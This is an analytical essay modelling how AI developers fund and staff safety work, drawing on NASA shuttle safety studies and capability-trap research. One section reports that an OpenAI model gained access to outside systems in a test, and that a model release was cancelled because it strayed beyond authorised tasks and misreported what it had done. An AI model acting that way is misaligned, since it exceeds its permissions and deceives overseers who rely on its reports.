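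When the calculation covers one company instead of the whole economy, it also assumes that the company can buy more chips without raising their price much. Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 because it had underestimated how much hardware it needed and had to pay a premium to buy more at short notice. Expansion can therefore raise a developer's costs, which weakens the loop.

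There are signs that the loop can slow. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, though even 47% a quarter compounds to nearly fivefold growth a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and users while it had $600 billion in compute commitments. OpenAI responded that it was "firing on all cylinders".

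Long-term contracts make a slowdown harder to absorb. By Tully's count, Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion it has promised under seven infrastructure contracts. If revenue falls short of expectations, the company has to draw on its reserves, raise more capital or cut something other than compute, such as staff.

### Three rules for funding safety

A company might give safety a fixed share of its budget, a fixed sum, or whatever remains after it has met its product needs. Product needs cover everything the company thinks it must spend to build, run and sell its models, including on capability research.

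Suppose a developer has a budget of $10 billion, spends $500 million of it on safety and doubles its total budget every year. These numbers are invented. The outcome under the remainder rule depends on how fast product needs grow, so the table shows two cases.

| Funding rule | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | $500m (5%) | $1,000m (5%) | $2,000m (5%) | $4,000m (5%) |
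| Fixed sum | $500m (5%) | $500m (2.5%) | $500m (1.3%) | $500m (0.6%) |
| Remainder, product needs grow 95% a year | $500m (5%) | $1,475m (7.4%) | $3,876m (9.7%) | $9,559m (11.9%) |
| Remainder, product needs grow 105% a year | $500m (5%) | $525m (2.6%) | $76m (0.2%) | Nothing |

If safety receives a fixed share of the budget, its funding grows at the same rate as the total. If it receives a fixed sum, growth in the total budget adds nothing to safety funding, and safety's share halves each time the budget doubles. The number of safety researchers may even fall in this case, because if the cost of an employee doubles, as it roughly did at Anthropic, the same sum pays for half as many people.

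The remainder rule can produce the largest safety budget or none at all, because a small percentage change in the much larger sums that determine the remainder can change it by a large percentage. In the last row, safety spending rises slightly in the first year and then collapses. The first-year dollar figure gives no sign of the collapse, but safety's share almost halves that year.

The ranking changes in a bad year. If the budget comes in 5% below plan and product needs stay the same, safety funding set as a fixed sum loses nothing, funding set as a fixed share falls by 5%, and funding planned as the remaining 5% of the budget falls to zero. Compute contracts that a company cannot cancel make this last outcome more likely, since they keep product needs high when income falls. A company that wanted to protect safety funding in both booms and slumps could combine the rules, for example by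 promising a share of the budget with a minimum sum.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and against its stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". This duty does not specify what share of money, staff or compute should go to safety, so a general duty of this kind does not determine which rule a company follows.

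### Why a growing company falls short of its target

Even a company that sincerely follows the fixed-share rule can have too few safety researchers, because it takes time to fill posts. Let $T$ be the total staff, growing at the continuous rate $g$. Let $S$ be the safety staff, $\sigma$ the share that managers intend safety to have, and $\tau$ the average delay in years between needing a researcher and having one. Then

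$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{\sigma T - S}{\tau}.$$

The company wants $\sigma T$ safety researchers at its present size, so it has $\sigma T - S$ unfilled posts. It fills them at the rate $1/\tau$ and immediately replaces anyone who leaves.

The actual safety share is $s = S/T$. Hiring raises it and growth in total staff dilutes it:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \frac{\sigma - s}{\tau} - gs.$$

The share stops changing when the two terms on the right cancel, which happens at

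$$s^* = \frac{\sigma}{1 + g\tau}.$$

With an intended share of 10%, the formula gives these results:

| Growth of total staff | Share with a delay of 6 months | Share with a delay of 1 year | Share with a delay of 2 years | Target needed to hold 10% with a delay of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% a year | 9.2% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 12% |
| Doubling every year | 7.4% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 17% |
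| 2.7-fold a year, as at Anthropic | 6.7% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20% |

At Anthropic's growth rate, a company that aimed for a 10% safety share and took a year to fill a post would have a share of about 5%. If it did not automatically replace staff who left, the share would be lower still, at $\sigma/(1 + (g + a)\tau)$, where $a$ is the departure rate.

A falling safety share therefore does not by itself show that managers have changed their minds. Suppose that a company with 1,000 employees has been growing by 20% a year, with a delay of one year, an intended safety share of 10% and an actual share of 8.5%. It then starts doubling every year, while the intended share stays at 10%. After 12 months it has 2,000 employees, and its safety staff has grown from 85 to about 128, but their share has dropped to 6.4%.

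The number of vacancies can help distinguish a hiring delay from a change of intention. Once the share has settled, there are $g\tau$ unfilled safety posts for every filled one. A company that doubles every year with a one-year delay should have about 69 safety vacancies for every 100 safety researchers. If it has almost none, managers have probably lowered the target or never meant to reach it. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI that might allow a rough test, although one posting can represent several vacancies.

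The formula also makes the questionable assumption that some other department hires first and safety follows. If every department hired only up to a share of the existing staff, their targets would add up to the current headcount and the company would never grow.

Managers could avoid the shortfall by basing the safety target on the staff they expect to have later. If they plan $L$ years ahead, the share settles at $\sigma e^{gL}/(1 + g\tau)$. For a company that doubles every year with a one-year delay, planning about nine months ahead is enough to reach the full 10%. Anthropic books its compute further ahead than that, so a developer can plan this far ahead. A persistent shortfall that began as a delay may therefore become a choice if managers know about it and leave the target unchanged.

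The safety staff's share of total staff can also fall because the company hires more people to sell its models. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings over a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links OpenAI's expansion to a push to sell AI products to businesses.

A developer with 1,000 employees might have 300 researchers, 50 of whom work on safety. If it hires 1,000 more people, but only 120 of them for research, and safety keeps its one-sixth of the research staff, the company will have 70 safety researchers. Their share of all staff will have fallen from 5% to 3.5%, even though the balance between safety and capability research has not changed.

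### OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power

Companies seldom announce a target as specific as $\sigma$. OpenAI came close in July 2023, when it set up the superalignment team and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI closed the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge.

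The pledge was for a fixed amount, 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As OpenAI's total compute grew, that amount would become a smaller share of it, even if OpenAI kept its word. The pledge also set no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

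The difference matters a great deal in a growing company. Suppose OpenAI's compute tripled every year. An annual allocation equal to 20% of the July 2023 amount would be 6.7% of the company's compute after one year and 0.7% after three. An allocation of 5% would be 1.7% after one year and 0.2% after three.

Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received close to 20%. Its compute came from a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but the sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, wrote after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

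The lag formula does not explain the shortfall well. The promised amount was fixed, so growth did not move the target, and with quarterly budgets a reasonable $\tau$ is only 0.25 years. If OpenAI had closed the gap at that rate, the team would have had about 96% of its intended allocation by May 2024, ten months after the announcement. The repeated refusals suggest a decision about priorities. They also resemble the remainder rule, although Kahn's sources did not say what the company used the chips for instead.

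It is less certain whether OpenAI broke its promise. If it had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, a small allocation in the first would have been consistent with the pledge. The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or equity. Five of them backed Leike's account and said that access to compute worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had lacked compute from the start. The sources said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to secure its allocation, and that he never returned to work after the failed attempt. If they are right, the effective target for safety compute depended on one person and fell when he left.

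OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In a public reply to Leike, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work as the stakes rose. They described putting more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. OpenAI could therefore have reduced the superalignment team's compute while increasing compute for release testing. Checking this would require figures for all of OpenAI's safety compute, split between the two kinds of work.

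## How incidents raise safety effort and quiet periods lower it

A growing budget helps safety research only if managers give safety a share of it, and a serious incident can change their minds about that share within weeks. After an AI system causes harm or nearly does, managers may move money and people into safety work. The larger staff then fixes more problems, and incidents become rarer. This balancing loop also works in reverse. After a long quiet period, safety spending can look excessive, so managers cut it or let it lag behind other spending, and unresolved problems build up until one causes another incident.

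Managers see incidents, but they need to control risk, which can rise for years before an accident reveals it. The closest precedent for modelling the loop between incidents and safety effort comes from NASA, whose human spaceflight programme had fatal accidents in 1967, 1986 and 2003.

### Complacency and related patterns

Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, describe several small sets of feedback loops that recur in organisations before accidents. In one, which they call complacency, a high accident rate leads to close oversight through inspection, training and certification. Oversight lowers the accident rate until people stop believing that accidents will happen. The rules then seem needlessly strict, and budget pressure adds to the case for relaxing them. Accidents seldom follow at once, so the organisation concludes that reducing oversight was harmless. When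 accidents return, few people connect them with a decision made years before.

After a fire on the Apollo launch pad in 1967, NASA built what Marais and Leveson call one of the best system safety programmes of the time. Nearly two decades later, the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger described a "silent safety program". NASA had declared the shuttle operational after its test flights and then reduced or reorganised several safety groups, apparently because managers thought routine flights would need less safety work.

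After Challenger, NASA set up a new safety and quality office under an associate administrator. Marais and Leveson judge that the change failed in the long term, since many of the same weaknesses were evident after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that the safety programme had kept its name while most of its important functions had disappeared or passed to contractors. An AI developer's safety department could decline in the same way without losing staff.

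The paper also describes other patterns that weaken the response to an incident. An organisation may fix only the symptom, which prevents a repeat of the same accident and removes the pressure to look for deeper causes. Because safety programmes are slow to show results, it may also lower its safety goals or keep postponing them, and each reduction makes the next one easier.

Incident reports can also be misleading. If a company rewards the teams that report the fewest incidents, employees have a reason not to report them, and the company can look safer than it is. When the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. When it later withdrew the immunity, reports fell to about a sixth of their previous level. The number of near-collisions probably did not change nearly as much. A fall in reported incidents at an AI developer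 would be just as hard to interpret if employees were afraid to raise concerns.

Marais and Leveson suggest measuring risk continuously and using it to set the level of oversight, so that oversight does not depend on recent accidents. They also suggest tying safety goals to an outside standard, which makes the goals harder to lower unnoticed.

### The MIT models of the shuttle programme

Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) at MIT turned these ideas into simulations in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. They started with a causal loop diagram of the conditions that led to the Columbia accident. In a reinforcing loop called "Pushing the Limit", pressure to perform raised the launch rate, successful launches raised expectations, and higher expectations added to the pressure. This could not continue indefinitely, so the diagram places it inside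 a larger balancing loop, "Limits to Success". In a third loop, safety staff fixed problems, the fixes made people complacent, and complacency reduced safety work. Budget cuts reduced it further.

*A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models*, by Dulac, Owens and colleagues, has a later version of the diagram that labels the complacency loop "Problems have been Fixed". It also includes launch delays. Safety work can cause these delays, which give managers another reason to lower its priority.

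The first simulation had few variables, and its output oscillated. Risk rose unnoticed as safety work shrank. The group concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when the programme seemed highly successful. They thought the model was too simple to support much beyond that, and built a larger one.

In *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) describe the first version of the larger model. They drew on accident reports, books, interviews with current and former NASA employees, and Leveson's long experience with the agency. To keep the model understandable, they divided it into nine submodels that they could test separately.

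| Submodel | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Technical risk | How often anomalies, hazardous events and accidents occur |
| Launch rate | Launches per year, given expectations, the backlog of flights and safety delays |
| Perceived success | How well senior managers think the programme is doing |
| Safety resources | The part of NASA's budget that goes to safety |
| Safety staffing | The number and experience of safety staff at NASA and its contractors |
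| Safety status | The safety organisation's influence, morale and appeal to recruits |
| Safety efforts | How well safety staff find, track and reduce hazards |
| Incident learning | How many problems people report, investigate and fix, and how thoroughly |
| Shuttle ageing | Wear on the shuttles and the effect of maintenance |

Two of these submodels, resources and staffing, cover the same topics as a model of safety staffing in an AI developer. In the resources submodel, safety funding falls when expectations are high or the schedule is tight, particularly if NASA has recently operated safely. Funding affects the staffing submodel, which has four stocks: the number of safety employees at NASA, the number at its contractors, and the total experience of each group. Experience is therefore separate from headcount, as in the model with trainees and experienced researchers. Workload and training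 affect how fast staff learn, and an organisation that values safety attracts people who learn faster.

In the model, senior managers judge safety mainly by successful launches and accidents, while engineers also respond to the problems that colleagues report. Managers can therefore remain confident after engineers have become worried.

Under the model's standard settings, concern for safety rose above concern for performance after an accident, but only briefly. Work on underlying causes lasted roughly until the shuttle flew again. Risk dipped slightly and then resumed rising, partly because the shuttles were ageing and partly because NASA was again putting resources elsewhere. Leveson and colleagues also simulated NASA contracting out more work. This made little difference until NASA could no longer oversee its contractors properly, and beyond that point risk rose steeply. They stress that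 they were trying to understand what makes risk rise and fall, not to estimate the probability of an accident.

### The test of an independent technical authority

NASA set up an independent technical authority, as the Columbia investigators had recommended. The chief engineer delegated control over technical requirements to senior experts called warrant holders, whom the flight programmes neither paid nor managed. "Trusted agents" helped the warrant holders but also worked on the projects.

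This reform lowered risk in the first version of the large model. The result followed almost directly from the assumptions, which included that safety decision-makers were highly regarded and had more power, and that people could report without fear of retaliation. Dulac and colleagues then tested whether the authority would keep these advantages. They replaced the safety-status submodel with a submodel of the authority and ran the simulation 200 times, each time randomly varying the authority's inputs by up to 30% in either direction.

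More than 75% of the runs ended in lasting success. The authority's effectiveness peaked quickly, then declined slowly as people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources to more urgent work. It settled at a level that still kept risk low for a long time.

In the other runs, the authority gained influence at first and then lost nearly all of it, usually because it lacked staff, resources or support. Past a tipping point, reinforcing loops drove its influence down and risk up. Accidents brought more money for safety, but by then the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to use it well. Safety staff could not keep up with the problems and let the shuttle fly with more and more requirements unmet.

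The collapse shows how the balancing loop can fail even when managers respond to accidents as they should. A safety team needs influence as well as money, and influence may take longer to rebuild. OpenAI's superalignment team may have suffered a similar loss of influence, on a small scale, when Ilya Sutskever stopped coming to work.

The 75% figure depends on which inputs the modellers varied and by how much, so it is not an estimate of NASA's chance of success. The successful runs also had an accident around month 850. The 2005 paper connects it with ageing equipment, but Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, explain that the modellers inserted an incident near the end of the runs. The accident therefore tests how the authority would respond, and its date is not a prediction.

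### Early and late signs of rising risk

The group also used the simulations to look for measurements that could warn NASA before risk became dangerous. In the simulations, the number of waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a technical requirement, was a late indicator. Waivers accumulated as risk rose, but staff issued large numbers only once problems had overwhelmed them, when risk was already increasing fast.

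The number of open investigations changed sooner than the number of waivers. At first, staff could deal with additional problems by investigating faster, which is a balancing loop. As the workload grew, they cut corners and their fixes became less effective, so the same causes produced more incidents and the loop became reinforcing. A growing number of open investigations could therefore show, before the waivers accumulated, that the safety staff was approaching its limit.

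In the 2007 report, however, the number of investigations rises at the same time as risk, so it gives less early warning than the group's term "leading indicator" suggests. It can also stay low because nobody reports problems to the investigators. Dulac and colleagues recommended checking it against independent records and using several measures together.

The best warning would have been a measure of the authority's effectiveness and credibility, which were closely related to the point where risk began to climb. Nobody could measure them directly, so the group proposed watching whether the authority could still recruit the "best of the best". Employees know which assignments carry prestige, and good engineers will avoid a team they expect others to ignore. The quality of the authority's recruits, its staff turnover and its number of applicants could therefore show a decline even when its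 headcount does not.

An AI developer could track equivalents of all three measures by counting the exceptions it grants to its safety rules, the safety problems still under investigation, and the experienced researchers who choose safety teams over capability teams. Outsiders can usually see only some of those researchers. OpenAI's recruitment of Korbak, Wang and Balesni was a good sign by this last measure and their dismissal was a bad one, but three people are too few to establish a trend.

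### Later checks of the shuttle models

No published study appears to compare these simulations with what later happened at NASA. The agency soon changed the arrangement the group had modelled, when a new administrator moved technical authority from the network of warrant holders into NASA's existing engineering organisation. According to the 2007 report, the model already needed updating by the summer of 2005. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes a later system with separate authorities for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. The runs also covered 1,000 months, or about 83 years, whereas the shuttle flew for 30 years, from 1981 to 2011.

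One part of the project, its list of risks, was checked. Before running the simulations, the MIT group listed about 250 ways the technical authority might fail. NASA made its own list of about 100 without sharing it. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) reports that the MIT list included every risk on NASA's, but that nobody can tell whether NASA had missed the other risks or had considered and discarded them. The comparison supports the group's method of finding risks, but not the simulated rise and fall of the authority.

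The group made more effort to base a successor model, which covered the development of new spacecraft, on evidence. It interviewed 44 NASA employees and used public data on budgets and staff. Dulac writes in *A framework for dynamic safety and risk management modeling* that validating the models required extensive data collection and contact with NASA's workforce. Experts can confirm that a feedback loop exists and correct a modeller's misunderstanding of a decision, but their agreement does not show that the simulated effects have the right size or timing.

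In the successor model, enforcing the schedule very strictly changed the completion date by less than 2% but greatly harmed safety. Giving safety work higher priority early in the design reduced costs because engineers had less to redo. Both results depend on the model's assumptions about rework, and an AI developer that retrains models may face quite different costs from an agency that redesigns spacecraft.

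### A small model of a delayed response

The swings in the shuttle models came from many interacting loops, but three equations are enough to produce them. Let $x$ be the number of unresolved safety problems above a company's normal level, and let $y$ be the number of safety researchers above its normal staff. Either can be negative. Managers respond to the extra problems they perceive, $p$. The quantities change at the rates

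$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -by, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cp - ay, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{x-p}{\delta}.$$

Each additional researcher resolves $b$ more problems a year. Managers hire $c$ more researchers a year for each extra problem they perceive, and additional researchers leave at the departure rate $a$. In the last equation, the number of problems managers perceive lags behind the actual number by an average of $\delta$ years, because tests and investigations take time.

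As an illustration, take the invented values $b = 2$, $c = 0.5$ and $a = 0.2$. Suppose at first that there is no delay, so $p = x$, and that an incident reveals 20 extra problems. The company starts hiring, and after about 20 months the number of problems is back to normal, but the company now has about eight more safety researchers than usual. They continue to reduce the backlog, so managers see little left to do and hire fewer replacements. After 3.2 years, there are 15 fewer problems than normal, and the safety staff is back to its usual size but still shrinking. At 4.8 years, the number of problems is normal again, but the company is six researchers short. The backlog therefore keeps growing and peaks at 11 problems above normal after 6.3 years.

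Without a delay, then, each peak is about half as high as the one before. To find out how much delay the loop can tolerate, assume that the quantities vary in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$. Substituting this into the three equations gives

$$\delta\lambda^3 + (1+a\delta)\lambda^2 + a\lambda + bc = 0.$$

At the boundary between shrinking and growing swings, $\lambda$ equals $i\omega$, where $\omega$ is the frequency of a steady oscillation. The imaginary part of the equation then gives $\omega^2 = a/\delta$, and the real part gives $(1+a\delta)\omega^2 = bc$. Combining them yields the longest delay at which the swings do not grow:

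$$\delta^* = \frac{a}{bc-a^2} = \frac{0.2}{1-0.04} \approx 0.21 \text{ years}.$$

The swings therefore die out if the delay is shorter than about 2.5 months and grow if it is longer. At that limit, $\omega^2$ is 0.96, so one complete swing takes $2\pi/\omega$, or about 6.4 years.

| Delay in noticing problems | Years per swing | Each peak compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 53% |
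| 1 month | 6.3 | 69% |
| 3 months | 6.5 | 112% |
| 6 months | 6.9 | 189% |
| 1 year | 7.9 | 335% |

Real swings could not grow forever, since a company cannot have fewer than zero problems or hire without limit, so the equations are reliable only for small departures from normal. They still show that a stronger reaction is not always better. If managers hired twice as many people for each perceived problem, the longest tolerable delay would fall from 2.5 months to about five weeks.

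The delay has the same effect if it occurs elsewhere in the loop. A company might notice problems at once but need 1.5 years, the figure used in the staffing model, to train new hires. Each peak would then be about 4.5 times as high as the last. Experienced staff from other teams can help sooner, and a new rule or a postponed release can take effect within days. But managers can also reverse these measures quickly when their concern fades.

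A minimum staffing level can stop the cycle. In the example without a delay, suppose the company never lets its safety staff fall below normal. The staff returns to normal after 3.2 years and stays there, and the number of problems remains 15 below normal. The 2007 report similarly proposes stabilising NASA's safety work by enforcing standards from outside.

The equations above leave out the new problems that new AI models bring. If the company acquired ten extra problems a year, it would need five more researchers to keep up. Its backlog would also settle at two problems above normal, because without visible problems its managers would not replace the extra researchers who leave. A company that hires only in response to problems can therefore keep a larger safety staff only while it has a larger backlog.

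### OpenAI's response to incidents in 2026

OpenAI's actions in August and September 2026 are a recent example of a developer responding to concerns about its own models. An unreleased OpenAI model had gained access to outside systems during an internal test of hacking ability, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* refers to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A second concern in the statement was early evidence that another forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. It said that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident.

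On 7 August OpenAI announced that it would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework already required such safeguards at the Critical level, so OpenAI might have taken these steps without the incident.

Eleven days later the company went further by tightening the isolation of its tests, limiting network access and permissions across its research systems, and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework.

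Meanwhile, OpenAI continued its releases with GPT-6 Astra in September, followed by GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It had expected to launch the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

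Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised tasks, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Gangwar writes that observers had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, so the cancellation probably had a commercial cost.

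The cancellation resembles what Marais and Leveson recommend, because OpenAI acted on measured risk before the model reached the public. It also shows that safety tests could still stop a launch two months after the reported break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team. It does not show how many launches a stricter standard would have stopped.

OpenAI thus changed its rules, its training plans and one release date, all of which it could do faster than train new researchers. It is harder to tell whether it also enlarged its safety staff, because public estimates of that staff's size differ by more than a factor of ten. The October dismissals suggest a reduction, but the outside assessors announced in November may have added capacity. Tighter rules can also increase the work of existing staff, who have to run more tests and review more requests for access, and this may leave them less time for longer-term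 research.

A few months of events cannot show a cycle. In the small model a full cycle takes more than six years, and NASA's three fatal accidents were 19 and 17 years apart. Even those two similar intervals are weak evidence of a regular cycle. OpenAI's measures are consistent with the half of the cycle in which safety effort rises, but also with a lasting change in its standards or a rise in risk unrelated to earlier complacency.

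The difference would show only after a quiet period. In the shuttle model, attention to underlying causes faded once flights resumed. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI to resuming flights is restarting the training run it paused in August. If the company then grants more exceptions to the new rules, leaves safety posts empty and lets investigations pile up, the loop has probably begun to lower safety effort.

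## How release deadlines take time from safety research

Stricter rules after an incident give safety staff more to test before each launch. If the launch date stays the same, they may have to put off research that would have made the next model quicker to test, which leaves them even less time for research when that model arrives.

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes the same pattern in manufacturing and engineering and calls it the capability trap. "Capability" there means how well a work process runs, not what an AI system can do.

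### The four loops of the capability trap

An organisation's output depends on how long people work and how good the process is. Repenning and Sterman treat process capability as a stock. Improvement work adds to it after a delay, and it falls as machines wear out and procedures go out of date. When output falls short of a target, people have three ways to close the gap.

They can work harder, for example by skipping breaks or staying late. Output rises at once, but only for as long as the extra effort lasts. They can also work smarter by finding and removing the causes of defects. An hour spent this way can make every later hour more productive, but the results may take months for a single machine and years for something as complex as product development. Or they can take shortcuts by using time meant for maintenance, training and documentation to produce more now. All three are balancing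 loops, because each reduces the gap that set it off.

The remaining loop, reinvestment, is reinforcing. When a process is good enough to meet its targets with time to spare, people can use that time to improve it further, but when it misses them, they have less time for improvement and the process gets worse.

Shortcuts are tempting because capability takes time to fall after people stop maintaining it. In one of the paper's simulations, shifting effort from improvement to production raises output at first, then leaves it lower than before. Shifting effort towards improvement lowers output at first, then leaves it higher than before.

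Managers can easily learn the wrong lesson from this. Suppose a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker. Under pressure, workers get two hours by cutting breaks and take the other four from improvement work. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output but not where the time came from, and so overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. When the process later deteriorates, the manager concludes that the workers are slacking again and applies more pressure. The mistake is harder to correct if workers hide their shortcuts, and companies make it worse by promoting people who rescue troubled projects over those who prevent the trouble. The paper takes its title from an engineer's remark about this.

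### Evidence from factories and engineering departments

The idea came from field research. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) draws on 64 interviews to compare two improvement programmes in one division of a US carmaker. One programme cut the average time needed to make a product from about 15 days to less than one. The other, which was meant to speed up product development, missed most of its goals, although the same executive led both. Engineers said they had no time to learn the new tools, and one said, "The only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product launch." Managers blamed the engineers' lack of discipline.

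Repenning and Sterman attribute the different results mainly to delays. Changes in the factories brought benefits within months, but a development project took more than three years. They predict that the trap is more likely when improvement takes longer to bring benefits, when more things change in the meantime, and when staff have less spare time. All three conditions probably hold for safety research at a fast-growing AI developer.

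The study has clear limits, some of which Repenning and Sterman point out. It covers two programmes in one organisation, and hindsight can distort people's memories of a failure. The model was also built from these cases, so they cannot serve as an independent test of it.

Better numbers come from the chemicals company Du Pont, which found in 1991 that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than industry leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its equipment was running 10–15% less of the time. A team built a system dynamics model of the problem and turned it into a role-playing game for employees. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the resulting programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants without it.

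BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, later used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, as managers had expected from the model, but the average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58.

These results support the claim that improvement can make things worse before it makes them better, but they do not isolate the cause. Plants were not assigned to the programme at random, and Lima's employees worked under the threat of closure for part of the time. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit* also reports that company-wide cuts at Du Pont limited the programme's expansion, so escaping the trap once does not guarantee staying out of it. *The Capability Trap* acknowledges that most evidence comes from manufacturing and petrochemicals, and it extends the idea to health care, prisons and foster care as a hypothesis. Applying the idea to AI safety teams is also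 a hypothesis.

### A tipping point in product development

Safety testing before a launch resembles product development more than it resembles pump maintenance. In *Past the Tipping Point*, Repenning, Gonçalves and Black (2001) model a company that launches one product a year. Its engineers divide their time between fixing problems in this year's product and early design work on next year's. When time is short, managers prioritize the product closest to launch, so next year's product reaches testing with more flaws.

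The outcome depends on whether the company starts above or below a tipping point. If it completes 60% of its planned early work this year, it completes about 75% next year and nearly all of it the year after. If it completes only 40% this year, it completes about 25% next year, and the share keeps falling towards zero. In the simulations, a company that starts in good condition recovers from a single year with 20% extra work but never recovers from one with 25% extra. A company with a fuller normal schedule can recover only from smaller overloads.

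### A model of release testing

A similar model can describe safety staff. Imagine a developer with 100 trained safety researchers who divide their time between release testing and research that makes later testing cheaper, such as work on automated tests. Let $P$ be the company's stock of safety methods and $n$ the number of releases a year. Testing a release takes $10/P$ person-years, so doubling the stock halves the work. Everyone who is not testing does research, and each person-year of research adds 0.01 to $P$. Methods go out of date at a rate of 0.4 a year. The stock then changes at the rate

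$$\frac{dP}{dt} = 0.01\left(100 - \frac{10n}{P}\right) - 0.4P.$$

All the numbers are invented. $P$ has no natural unit, but at $P = 1$ a release takes ten person-years to test.

The stock is steady when research adds as much as ageing removes. Setting $dP/dt$ to zero and multiplying by $P$ gives $0.4P^2 - P + 0.1n = 0$, so

$$P = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 0.16n}}{0.8}.$$

The larger solution is a stable level, to which $P$ returns after a small disturbance. The smaller one is a tipping point. If $P$ falls below it, testing takes so much time that research can no longer replace the methods that go out of date.

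| Releases a year | Stable level of $P$ | Tipping point | Staff testing at the stable level | Staff doing research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28 | 0.22 | 9 | 91 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 1.81 | 0.69 | 28 | 72 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 40 | 60 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 50 | 50 |
| More than 6.25 | None | None | – | – |

At 6.25 releases a year, the stable level and the tipping point are equal. Above that rate, the square root has no real value, so neither exists and $P$ declines from any starting level.

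Suppose a company at the stable level for six releases a year speeds up to nine because of competition. On the first day, the number of staff doing testing rises from 40 to 60. After about 2.2 years, $P$ has fallen to 1.0, and 90 people are testing. Every release has still received its full testing, so managers have had little reason to think anything was wrong.

If the surge lasts 2.5 years, $P$ falls to about 0.9, which is below the tipping point. It keeps falling after the surge ends, even though returning to six releases a year frees almost a third of the testers and looks like a recovery. About four years later, all 100 researchers are testing and none are doing research. Past that point, they cannot finish the tests. The delay would make it hard to connect the collapse with a surge that had ended years before.

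A surge that ends before the tipping point also does lasting harm. After one year at nine releases, $P$ is about 1.3, and the company then needs almost seven years at six releases a year to regain half of what it lost. A company that normally makes four releases a year could make nine a year for the same 2.2 years and still have $P$ at about 1.5, three times its tipping point.

### Release frequency and testing time at AI developers

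The pace of releases is only partly known. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years at OpenAI, or about 3.4 a year. That figure leaves out any launches he did not oversee, and the pace may have increased. The work that launches create also depends on how many tests related models can share. If GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each needed only a quarter of the testing that GPT-6 Astra did, the three launches would count as 1.5 releases in the stock-and-flow model.

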